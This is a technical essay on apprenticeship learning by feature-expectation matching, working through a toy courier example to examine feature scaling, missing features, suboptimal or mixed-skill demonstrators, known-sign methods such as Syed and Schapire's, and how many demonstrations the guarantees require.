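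The designer also chooses the unit of each feature, which determines how much reward a learner can lose for a given matching error. Suppose the designer records quiet on a scale from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. The expert courier's totals become (6, 0.4). A learner that divides its time equally between roads A and C has totals of (6, 0.1), so its error is 0.3, within a tolerance of 0.5. In the old units, the learner's totals are (6, 1) and the expert's are (6, 4). With true weights of (0.2, 0.8) in those units, the expert earns 4.4 and the learner only 2.0.

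The bound still holds if the designer uses the right weights. If a feature is shrunk tenfold, its weight must be ten times larger to describe the same reward, so the weights in the new units are (0.2, 8). Their absolute values sum to 8.2, not to at most 1 as the designer assumed, and the correct bound of 8.2 × 0.3 = 2.46 is above the actual loss of 2.4.

Neu and Szepesvári based their main objection to Abbeel and Ng's method on this problem. They argue that it contains a hidden assumption, namely that the designer knows the correct scales of the features. Their example has two features with true weights of √2/2 each. The learner matches the expert on the second feature and misses by ε on the first, where the expert's total is zero. (The printed example sets the learner's second total to zero, but the calculation that follows requires it to equal the expert's.) They then multiply the features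 by λ₁ and λ₂ and leave the weights alone. If the expert's total on the second feature is m, the ratio of the learner's value to the expert's is

1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × (ε/m)

With ε = 0.1 and m = 5, the learner's value is 98% of the expert's when λ₁ = λ₂, zero when λ₁ = 50λ₂, and the negative of the expert's when λ₁ = 100λ₂.

This objection to the theorem fails because the bound limits the difference in value, not the ratio. Rescaling the features while keeping the weights fixed also changes the true reward. In the original units, with λ₁ = 50 and λ₂ = 1, the weight vector has a Euclidean length of about 35.4 instead of 1. The bound grows by the same factor, to about 3.54, which is just enough to cover the value the learner loses.

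The objection is sound as practical advice, because anyone applying the theorem has to know roughly how large the weights are in the chosen units. A guess can fail badly in one of Neu and Szepesvári's test problems, a sailing task. Five of its six features have weights between −1 and −4, but the sixth, for heading into the wind, has a weight of −100,000. In those units, a matching error of 0.1 allows a loss of about 10,000. Dividing the whole reward by 100,013 brings the weights within the limit, but the other five features then have weights of at most 0.00004, so a learner could ignore them and still appear to match the expert's value.

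Designers can deal with this by setting a separate tolerance for each feature. If they can bound the size of each weight by Wᵢ, the loss from gaps of dᵢ is at most W₁|d₁| + … + W_k|d_k|. A feature such as collisions, which might matter a great deal, then needs a much closer match than one such as lane preference. The bounds are easier to judge when every feature runs from 0 to 1, because Wᵢ is then the most that changing feature i alone could change the reward of one step.

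Benac and colleagues encountered the same freedom of scale when they tried to measure how much information was missing from a dataset. In a linear reward, a modeller can make a missing variable as small as they like and increase its weight to compensate, leaving the reward unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed how the missing information could enter the reward before measuring its size.

### What happened when the features were distorted

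Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect of poor features in a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, and the expert followed an optimal policy for ten runs of 100 steps. They compared the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with their own method, which adjusts a reward until the resulting policy resembles the expert's. The learner received either the original features, random linear combinations of them, or features with added noise of up to half each feature's maximum.

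| Features given to the learner | Mean error, max-margin | Mean error, natural gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0473 | 0.0051 |
| Linearly transformed | 0.0702 | 0 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.2473 | 0.0163 |

The transformation was invertible, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, with zero representation error. Only the size of the weights changed. The max-margin error rose most when noise made the features inaccurate. The increase from 0.0473 to 0.0702 is weak evidence of a real difference, because the results for the original features had a deviation of 0.1476, about three times their mean.

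Neu and Szepesvári measured these errors as the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits. By that measure, a courier who always takes road A differs from the 60/40 expert by 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is worse than the max-margin result with noisy features. Yet both couriers earn 5 under equal weights on speed and quiet. The test therefore shows that the max-margin algorithm copied the expert's actions much less faithfully when its features were noisy, but it doesn't show how much reward the algorithm lost, which is what Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns.

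### When the learner sees less than the expert

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied the loss in true reward when a teacher knows the true features but the learner sees only some of them or certain fixed combinations of them. Self-driving cars are often in the learner's position, because their sensors do not directly report everything that a human driver takes into account.

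Their simplest example is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher follows the best policy, which goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between the two rightmost cells. The mirror image of this policy goes left and alternates between the two leftmost cells. If every starting cell is equally likely, both policies spend the same discounted time in the middle cell, so a learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations exactly could end up with either. With exactly these rewards and γ = 0.9, the teacher's policy has a value of about 6.2 and the mirror image about −6.2.

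A worse teacher would be safer here. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, its policy is worth only about 2.1. But the mirror image of that policy is worth −2.1, so the learner's worst case improves by about 4, counting only deterministic policies as Haug and colleagues do. An optimal expert therefore doesn't protect the learner against a missing feature.

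Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk, ρ. It is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot see. When the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the Euclidean length of the weights on those features. If the learner matches everything it can see, then

loss ≤ ρ × ‖μE − μ‖₂

where the feature expectations include the hidden features. Haug and colleagues scale the true weights to length 1, but the formula works in any units. For the courier's collisions, the hidden weight has size 0.5 and the totals differ by 6, so the bound is 3, exactly the loss calculated earlier.

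The designer can't measure a gap on hidden features, so their main theorem replaces it with the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. It also allows for an imperfect match:

loss < ε/σ + ρ × (largest distance between two policies)

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the learner's view scales any difference that the learner can see. It equals 1 if the learner only lacks some features. In the courier's problem, the two most distant policies are "always colliding A", with totals of (10, 0, 10), and "always B", with (0, 10, 0). They are 17.3 apart, which gives a bound of about 8.7 when the visible features match perfectly, but the true worst case is 5. The bound is loose because it includes differences in speed and quiet that the match has already ruled out.

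Haug and colleagues also found the bound loose in their experiments. They used 20-by-20 grids with 100 true features and gave learners random partial views of those features. Learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, though their results varied less as the risk fell. High risk did less harm when γ was larger. A learner that discounts the future only slightly can do well by finding one good region, even a distant one, without recognising the others.

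They also let the teacher reveal features one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the teaching risk most. This worked better than revealing features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's response to every candidate feature. In small grids, the teacher usually began with a cell that had a high reward or an obstacle. A designer who doesn't know the true weights can't compute the teaching risk, but can apply the same idea by starting with the features whose weights might be largest.

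### Learned and generated features

In more recent methods, a neural network constructs the features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train this network on the learner's own experience while the learner adjusts its policy to match the expert's feature totals. They acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure that the features cover the expert's reward without privileged information. They assume that features able to distinguish many kinds of behaviour will be rich enough.

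They tested this on ten simulated control tasks, giving the learner one demonstration of each without the expert's actions. The average return, scaled to be comparable across tasks, was 16% higher than that of competing methods. The researchers knew the true rewards, so this result is direct evidence about value, unlike the errors that Neu and Szepesvári reported.

The results varied across the six kinds of features that Jain and colleagues compared. The best features came from a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Features from a fixed random network did well on the four-legged robot but poorly on the simulated cheetah and walker. Features from a network trained to predict which action connected two states showed the opposite pattern. A designer with a new task and no known reward has no such scores for judging which features are good enough.

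Language models can also suggest which features might matter in a task from a short description. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start with a list of candidate features and look for those that the demonstrations may have neglected. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on the cup.

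Their method compares how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations of robots that pursue or ignore it. The robot names the doubtful features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. This improved the recovered rewards in simulation and in a study with a physical robot arm. But the method can only find neglected features that are already on the list. If neither the designer nor the language model had thought of the laptop, the robot could not have checked its distance from it. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also asks people about neglected features, and it too assumes a given list and a linear reward.

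Most current theory still assumes that the reward has the form the method expects. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) covers experts whose behaviour the learner's policies cannot reproduce, but it assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train policies with written comments on each action instead of numerical scores, but their performance guarantee relies on a reward that is linear in features, which they call a standard assumption.

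In some settings, a designer cannot correct the list of features later. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies learners that receive only the expert's feature values, without the underlying states or actions. One of its examples is learning to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's actions. If the designer keeps only the feature values, the expert's total for a missing feature cannot be computed later, so it is worth storing the original recordings.

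## Judging whether the expert is good enough

The guarantee covers good and bad experts alike, but users usually want to know how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy. Write π\* for the policy with the highest value under the true weights. The learner's shortfall then splits into two parts:

value(π\*) − value(π) = [value(π\*) − value(πE)] + [value(πE) − value(π)]

The left-hand bracket is the expert's own shortfall. Matching limits only the right-hand bracket, which is at most ε.

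Suppose the courier's true weights are w\* = (0.9, 0.1). The 60/40 expert earns 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, while "always A" earns 9, the most any policy can earn. The expert's shortfall is 3.2, and a learner that matches the expert perfectly has the same shortfall. The reward of the learner at (6.3, 3.6) can differ from the expert's by at most 0.4, so its shortfall must lie between 2.8 and 3.6. It earns 6.03, a shortfall of 2.97.

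Closer matching can't make up for a weak expert, because the bound also limits how much the learner can outperform the expert. If the user can accept a total shortfall of 1, this courier is unsuitable, however many runs the designer records. A courier with a shortfall of 0.7 would be good enough if ε is at most 0.3.

A designer who doesn't know w\* can still work out which weights would make the expert good enough. For each candidate w, the designer finds the best policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and compares its value with w·μE. If the courier's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the expert's shortfall is 8w₁ − 4 when speed matters more and 12w₂ − 6 when quiet matters more. The expert is therefore within 1 of the optimum if the weight on speed is between about 0.42 and 0.625. A user who can't name an exact weight may still be sure that speed matters three times as much as quiet.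 In that case w₁ is 0.75 and the shortfall is 2, so the expert isn't good enough.

### Value under the user's reward

Abbeel and Ng describe an expert who tries to maximise an unknown reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and they measure the learner's performance by the same reward. The user may want something different, but the guarantee also applies to the user's reward if it can be expressed in terms of the features. An expert is therefore competent if their behaviour has a high value under the user's reward, whatever the expert was trying to do.

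A courier who loves quiet, with weights (0.2, 0.8), always takes road B. Under the courier's own weights, this is the best possible choice, with a value of 8. For a user with weights (0.9, 0.1), the same trips are worth 1 out of a possible 9, and a learner that matches the courier also scores 1.

Experts may also aim lower than the user would like. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of looking for the best. Their example is a novice who lands a simulated lunar lander without crashing, but slowly or jerkily. The novice may be satisfied with that, but a user who wants smooth landings should look for another demonstrator.

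An expert who knows that a machine is watching may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models teaching as a game between a person and a robot, and proves that the person's best choice is sometimes a demonstration that doesn't maximise reward but teaches the robot faster. For example, a courier who normally takes road A might take road B half the time to show the learner what it is like. The demonstrated totals are then (5, 5), worth 5 to the user with weights (0.9, 0.1), while the courier's normal trips would have been worth 9. If the designer plans to match features, demonstrators should do the job as they normally would and not try to teach.

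### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When several people provide demonstrations, the designer usually estimates μE by averaging over all the runs. The learner then tries to match the average demonstrator, whose value is the average of the individual demonstrators' values, as Shah and colleagues note.

When several experts supply the data, the learner's result depends on how much each one recorded as well as on how good each one was. Suppose three couriers supply equal numbers of runs: one always takes road A, one is the 60/40 courier, and one always takes road C. Their average totals are (6, 2). With weights (0.9, 0.1), the three earn 9, 5.8 and 2, and a learner that matches the average earns 5.6. If the courier on road C supplies half of the runs and the others a quarter each, the learner earns only 4.7.

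If more speed and more quiet are both good, the designer can safely drop the courier on road C, because splitting trips evenly between A and B gives totals of (5, 5), compared with that courier's (2, 2). Choosing between the other two couriers requires some idea of the weights. With weights (0.2, 0.8), "always A" earns 2.0 and the 60/40 courier earns 4.4.

Averaging features doesn't cancel the demonstrators' mistakes the way a vote can. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models on games by players below a chosen level and found that the models can outperform those players. The models predict how likely each move is, and picking the most likely one amounts to a majority vote among the players. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), voting removes errors if the experts' errors are uncorrelated and the model faces only situations the experts covered.

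If many couriers each take road A 60% of the time and road B 40%, a vote on their actions gives the policy "always A". When speed matters most and the trips on B are mistakes, this policy is worth 9, compared with 5.8 for the average courier. But if the true weights are (0.2, 0.8), it is worth only 2.0, while the average courier achieves 4.4. Voting relies on the most common action being right. Matching feature expectations doesn't need that assumption, but it reproduces the couriers' mistakes.

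### Beating a weak expert when the signs are known

Syed and Schapire look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. The designer first recodes every bad feature so that more is better, for example by replacing "collision" with "no collision". The true weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to sum to 1. The best guaranteed advantage is

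v\* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of w·(μ(π) − μE)

where the policies include lotteries. The worst weights put everything on the feature where the learner gains least. So v\*, which Syed and Schapire call the game value, is the largest amount by which a policy can beat the expert on every feature at once.

The game value is never negative. For any fixed weights, an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert. By the minimax theorem, the learner can also do at least as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

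The careless courier divides trips 50/30/20 between roads A, B and C, with totals of (5.4, 3.4). The game value is 0.6, which a learner at (6, 4) gains on each feature. No policy can guarantee more, because under equal weights the best possible value is 5 and this expert's is 4.4. The gain comes entirely from avoiding road C. The expert spends 2 of its 10 discounted steps there, and each yields 0.4 of speed and quiet combined instead of 1. Avoiding the road therefore adds 1.2 in total, or 0.6 per feature.

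The method doesn't correct a poor balance between features, because any correction would make the learner do worse on one of them. With w\* = (0.9, 0.1), the 50/30/20 expert earns 5.2 and the learner 5.8, but the optimum is 9. Knowing the signs of the weights reduces the shortfall from 3.8 to 3.2. Closing the remaining gap would require knowing how much more speed matters than quiet.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags, finds a policy with

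value(π) ≥ value(πE) + v\* − ε

with high probability, where ε now covers all the errors of estimation and computation. This bound has no upper limit, so the learner may do much better than a bad expert. If the designer gets a sign wrong, however, the learner can do worse than the expert by more than ε. Suppose the user actually dislikes quiet roads and has weights (0.3, −0.7). The learner's extra 0.6 on both features then changes its value by 0.18 − 0.42 = −0.24, whereas a perfect match would have lost nothing.

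### What happened in the driving test

Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert, the "fast" one, drove at top speed and ignored collisions. Another, the "bad" one, drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran their own method without any expert.

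| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Known signs, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced the bad expert's collisions and off-road driving exactly. When the learner was given the signs of the reward weights, it eliminated both and drove faster. It beat the bad expert on every feature, so the game value was positive and the improvement was guaranteed.

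The theorem guaranteed only that the learner would do about as well as the fast expert. That expert already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could improve on all three features, and the game value was zero. The learner happened to have fewer than half as many collisions as the expert, which matters a great deal to a user who cares about safety. But a designer can't count on such a gain, because copying the expert would have met the same guarantee.

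The learner given the fast expert also had more collisions than the learner with no expert, so an expert who neglects safety can be worse than none. With an expert, the method guards against the possibility that only speed matters, which prevents the learner from driving much more slowly than the expert.

Without an expert, the method replaces μE with zero and looks for the policy whose smallest feature total is as large as possible. For the courier, that policy divides trips equally between A and B, with totals of (5, 5). The method gives the same policy if the only demonstrator always takes road C, since that courier's equal totals don't indicate how to balance speed and quiet. The 60/40 courier's unequal totals do indicate a balance, which is helpful if the weights are (0.9, 0.1), because that courier earns 5.8 and the (5, 5) policy earns 5. If the weights are (0.2, 0.8), the same balance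 is misleading, since the courier earns only 4.4 and the (5, 5) policy still earns 5.

Without an expert, the scales of the features matter as much as their signs. In the driving test, each step scored ½ for avoiding a collision, ½ for staying on the road, and ½, ¾ or 1 for speed. Perfect safety therefore scored no higher than the slowest driving, so speed could never be the only feature with the smallest total. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road came first because Syed and Schapire coded the features this way.

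### When the sign of a feature is uncertain

Many features have no obvious sign. Some users may want a car to keep to the middle lane, and others may want it to keep right. Syed and Schapire advise listing such a feature together with its negative, but doing so removes the guaranteed gain.

If the learner gains d over the expert on a feature, it gains −d on that feature's negative. The smaller of the two is −|d|, which is never above zero. The learner at (6, 4) gains 0.6 over the 50/30/20 expert on both speed and quiet but loses 0.6 on each of their negatives, so including the negatives lowers its worst-case advantage from 0.6 to −0.6.

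Doubling a single feature is enough to bring the game value down to zero, but the learner may still be able to improve on the expert. Suppose the designer is sure that speed is good but unsure about quiet. A learner that takes A 66% of the time and B 34% has totals of (6.6, 3.4), which matches the 50/30/20 expert exactly on quiet and beats it by 1.2 on speed. This learner never does worse than the expert, whatever the sign of the weight on quiet, and it does better whenever speed has positive weight. But it and a plain copy of the expert both score zero on the worst-case objective, so that objective doesn't distinguish between them. To get the improvement, the designer has to require an exact match on the uncertain features and then maximise the smallest gain on the others.

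Some features are good only up to a point. More speed may be good below the speed limit and harmful above it. Splitting speed into "speed up to the limit" and "speed over the limit" gives two features with clear signs.

### Quirks, and experts who use AI

Paul Christiano objects in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that Abbeel and Ng's method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. A quirk is linearly measurable if it changes the total of some listed feature. The 50/30/20 courier's habit of taking road C is such a quirk because it lowers the totals for speed and quiet.

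Both parts of the complaint need a small qualification. An approximate match can beat the expert by up to ε, as the learner at (6.3, 3.6) did above. The learner also need not copy quirks that leave the totals unchanged. For example, the lottery between "always A" and "always B" matches the 60/40 courier without ever switching roads during a run.

Christiano argues that expert demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, so the behaviour the learner copies could go far beyond what people can do alone. He calls it a big open question whether this approach can make full use of the available AI. In the guarantee, μE then describes the person and the tool together, and the proof is unchanged. For example, if a route planner stops the 50/30/20 courier from taking road C, the expert's totals could rise from (5.4, 3.4) to (6, 4) before any learning starts. Syed and Schapire's method finds the same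 gain, but here the designer doesn't need to tell the learner any signs. Someone still has to judge whether the planner's advice serves the user.

### What other methods need to know

No learner can beat the expert under every allowed reward, so methods for learning from weak demonstrators use additional information about which behaviour is better.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start with the designer's guess at the reward, which they write as a cost. Their method looks for a reward close to this guess under which the expert is nearly optimal. A parameter α sets how much the guess counts, and with α = 0 the method reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning.

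Suppose the guessed weights for the 60/40 courier are (0.9, 0.1), with per-step averages and non-negative weights that sum to 1. The learner then takes road A with probability 0.6 + 0.8α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.25, it takes A 80% of the time and earns 7.4 against the expert's 5.8 if the guess is right. If the true weights are (0.2, 0.8), it earns 3.2 against the expert's 4.4. The designer has to choose α without knowing whether the guess is right.

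*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes a known list of candidate rewards instead of a single guess. It bounds a learner's total loss over a series of questions, even if the demonstrator's answers are not optimal. The bound grows with the square root of the demonstrator's total shortfall, so weak demonstrators still weaken the guarantee.

**How good each demonstrator is.** The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that learn a reward to explain a person's ranking of the demonstrations from best to worst. The resulting learner occasionally outperforms the best demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one sometimes narrows the set of rewards that fit. Suppose the optimal courier always takes road A, and the designer knows that the 60/40 courier earns at most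 1 less. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the weight on speed is then at most 0.625. A bound of 4 instead of 1 rules out no further weights, because the difference never exceeds 4 for any such weights.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires knowing who recorded each step, but not how skilled they are. The method trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the situation and the action. It then uses the classifier to estimate each person's skill and label actions as good or bad, and trains a learner to prefer the good ones. The good and bad labels can be swapped throughout, so an expert checks a few of them. The researchers used five checks and found that one worked about as well.

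In their hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data came from an optimal policy. They compared their method with GAIL, a standard method that trains a learner until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. The table gives the average reward on four simulated robots.

| Robot | GAIL on all the data | Pan and colleagues | GAIL on the optimal part only |
|---|---|---|---|
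| Ant | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Treating everyone as an expert worsened results on all four robots. But the test suited the new method, whose theory assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions. The researchers built their data exactly that way and set one of the method's parameters to the true share of optimal data, which a designer with real demonstrators wouldn't know.

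**Which direction is better for each feature.** Like Syed and Schapire, Shah and colleagues assume it is known whether more or less of each feature is better, but they compare the learner with individual demonstrations instead of their average. Their method penalises the learner whenever it fails to beat a demonstration by a margin on some feature. A run that beats a demonstration on every feature is better under any non-negative weights, so the person who gave that demonstration should accept it.

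They tested this on lunar lander runs by non-expert human players, whose average score was 173. The main version of their method scored 193, and the best existing method scored −75. Their four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so success depended heavily on the details of the method. The worst version learned its own features from people's judgments of which demonstrations were acceptable, instead of using features with known signs.

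Yang and colleagues normally require a small set of expert demonstrations in addition to the weaker ones. They also use written comments on individual actions, which describe how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it. A program generates these comments from rules about things like the distance to an object, so whoever writes the rules must already know what good behaviour looks like.

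They also tried doing without a separate expert set, using as expert data only the stretches in which the comments rated several actions in a row as good. On a task where a robot arm sweeps a block to a target, a loose filter left a set in which 22.7% of the samples came from the real expert. Plain behaviour cloning then succeeded 53.3% of the time, and cloning with the comments 72.0%. A strict filter raised the expert's share to 84.3%, and the comments no longer helped on this task. Plain cloning succeeded 94.7% of the time, and cloning with the comments 88.0%.

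*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines observations of a non-optimal expert with reinforcement learning to try to surpass the expert. It argues that such data are much easier to collect because nobody has to verify that the expert was optimal. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, so this approach doesn't help a designer who turned to demonstrations because the reward was too hard to write down.

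## Deciding how many demonstrations to collect

The calculations so far have used the expert's true feature expectations, μE, but a designer must estimate μE from a finite number of recordings. Any error in the estimate can add to the matching error. If the estimate is off by 0.2 on some feature and the learner misses the estimate by 0.3, the learner may miss the expert by 0.5.

### Averaging the recorded runs

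For each recorded run, the designer adds up the discounted features, and then averages the results over all m runs:

μ̂E = (1/m) × Σ over runs of [ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Three courier runs with speed totals of 6.9, 5.2 and 6.2 give an estimate of 6.1 for speed, against a true value of 6.

The inner sum is infinite, but a recording must stop after some number of steps H, which drops at most γᴴ/(1−γ) from each feature's total. Abbeel and Ng choose H so that this bound equals ε, the error they accept from stopping early, which gives H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)). Syed and Schapire use a slightly larger H, ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ). For the courier to lose at most 0.1 out of a possible 10, the first rule requires 44 steps and the second 47. With γ = 0.99, the first rule requires 459 steps to lose at most 1% of the largest possible total.

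When the features are never negative, stopping early always makes the estimate too low, and recording more runs doesn't fix it. In their work on the Frank-Wolfe method, Zahavy and colleagues mention an unbiased alternative. The run ends with probability 1−γ after every step, and the designer sums the features without discounting. The run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, the same weight discounting would give that step, so the estimate is correct on average.

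Random stopping makes the totals much noisier, though. If a feature equals 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, its discounted total is always 10. With random stopping, the total is the length of the run, which averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5. Designers with long enough recordings are usually better off discounting and accepting the small error from ending the sum when the recording ends.

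### Where the 2004 count comes from

Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many demonstrations are needed. For m independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true mean by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2mτ²). This bound holds however the numbers are distributed within that range.

A feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying it by 1−γ puts it between 0 and 1. For feature i, this gives

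P( (1−γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²)

The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. For k features,

P( at least one feature misses by more than τ ) ≤ 2k exp(−2mτ²)

Abbeel and Ng allow half of the total error ε for estimation and half for matching. If every feature is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the Euclidean distance is at most ε/2, because k squared errors of ε²/(4k) add up to ε²/4. They therefore set τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Requiring the chance of failure to be at most δ and solving for m gives

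m ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²) = 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Suppose there are 64 features, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The largest possible total is 100, so an error of 10% of the maximum means ε = 10 and ε(1−γ) = 0.1. The first factor is then 128/0.01 = 12,800. Multiplying it by ln(2,560), which is about 7.85, shows that the designer needs about 100,000 runs.

The formula is easy to misuse because authors measure ε in different units. Zahavy and colleagues restate the count as 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε², without the factor (1−γ)², because their proof assumes each run's totals lie between −1 and 1. Someone who put ε = 10 into that version would wrongly conclude that about 10 runs were enough.

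### Removing the factor of k

When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the worst possible loss is the largest gap on any single feature. It is then enough to estimate each total within ε/2, instead of within ε/(2√k). With τ = (1−γ)ε/2, the same derivation gives

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

For the same 64 features, this is 200 × 7.85, or about 1,570 runs. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm.

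| Features | Error, share of maximum | δ | Runs, Euclidean distance | Runs, largest single gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10% | 0.05 | 100,000 | 1,570 |
| 64 | 5% | 0.05 | 402,000 | 6,280 |
| 64 | 10% | 0.001 | 151,000 | 2,350 |
| 640 | 10% | 0.05 | 1,300,000 | 2,030 |

Halving the error quadruples either count, while much greater confidence costs only about 50% more.

Syed and Schapire proved a bound of this kind in 2007. Their formula has the same form but replaces ε with ε′, a third of what remains of ε after subtracting all the other errors. Even with no other errors, their theorem requires nine times as many runs, about 14,100. If the reward has a representation error of 0.01 per step, that uses up 2 of the allowed 10 and raises the count to about 22,100. At 0.05 per step, nothing is left for estimation and no number of runs is enough. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual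 Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives a bound that also has the number of features only inside a logarithm. For the same example, it requires about 6,800 runs of 300 steps.

Syed and Schapire believed the analysis also applied to Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, so they did not claim the smaller count as an advantage of their own algorithm. The analysis does apply if some policy can produce the estimated totals, but often no policy can. For the driver who likes speed on a clear road, the road is clear half the time whatever the driver does. If it was clear 53% of the time in the recordings by chance, the estimated total is 5.3, but every policy's true total is 5.

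The learner must then choose the closest achievable totals, and which totals are closest depends on how it measures distance. For example, a robot might have 64 features and a single setting. Each unit of the setting adds 9 to the first feature's total and 1 to each of the other 63. The expert uses setting 0, but good weather during the recordings made all 64 estimates too high by 0.1.

A learner that minimises Euclidean distance picks setting 0.05, which puts the first total 0.45 above the expert's, so an estimation error of 0.1 can cause a loss of 0.45. The Euclidean distance to the estimate also never falls below about 0.53, so a learner told to continue until the distance reached 0.1 would never stop.

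A learner that minimises the largest single gap picks setting 0.02, and its first total is only 0.18 too high. In general, the largest gap between this kind of learner's totals and the expert's true totals is at most twice the largest estimation error. Here the expert's own policy has totals within 0.1 of the estimates, so the closest policy does too, and its totals are therefore within 0.2 of the expert's. A designer who collects only 1,570 runs should therefore also match by the largest single gap. Syed and Schapire's algorithm does this if the designer lists every feature together with its negative.

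The 2004 demonstration count is larger because it accounts for matching feature expectations by Euclidean distance. Abbeel and Ng's printed proof covers only estimates of the expert's feature expectations that some policy can achieve. For other estimates, they refer to a longer version of the paper, which proves that the learner converges to a small ball around the estimate.

### The 2004 gridworld experiment

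Abbeel and Ng tested how many runs their algorithm needed in practice on the 128 by 128 grids. Each grid was divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region. The agent could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and it moved at random.

About one in ten regions had a reward, with a random weight between 0 and 1. The researchers scaled these weights to sum to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions. Each run started from a random cell, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The expert followed an optimal policy.

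They compared two versions of their algorithm, one using all 64 features and one using only the features of the rewarding regions, with three simpler methods:

- "mimic the expert" repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere;
- the "stochastic" method chose actions in each region with the frequencies the expert had used there;
- the "majority vote" method always took the expert's most common action in that region.

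Averaged over 20 grids, both versions of the matching algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. Knowing which regions carried rewards reduced the number further. The two methods that used one rule per region beat "mimic the expert" when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level because a single rule was too crude for a region's 256 cells.

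The test favoured feature matching in two ways. The matching algorithm had the exact transition probabilities, while the three simpler methods used only the recorded actions. The researchers also scored the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, which a designer can't identify without knowing the reward.

Even so, a few runs is far fewer than 100,000. One reason for the gap is that Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which each run's total is either zero or the maximum. Real totals usually vary much less. The 60/40 courier's speed total has a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with 5 in the worst case. To estimate both of the courier's totals within 0.5 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 877 runs, while a calculation using the actual spread gives about 26.

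The estimates for the grid's features also can't all be far off at once, because the agent is always in exactly one region and so the 64 totals add up to 100 in every run. The typical Euclidean error is therefore at most 1/√m of the maximum, however many regions there are. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, then gives a count of about 3,000 runs for the same error and confidence. This count is for Euclidean distance, so it works with the 2004 algorithm without any change to the matching.

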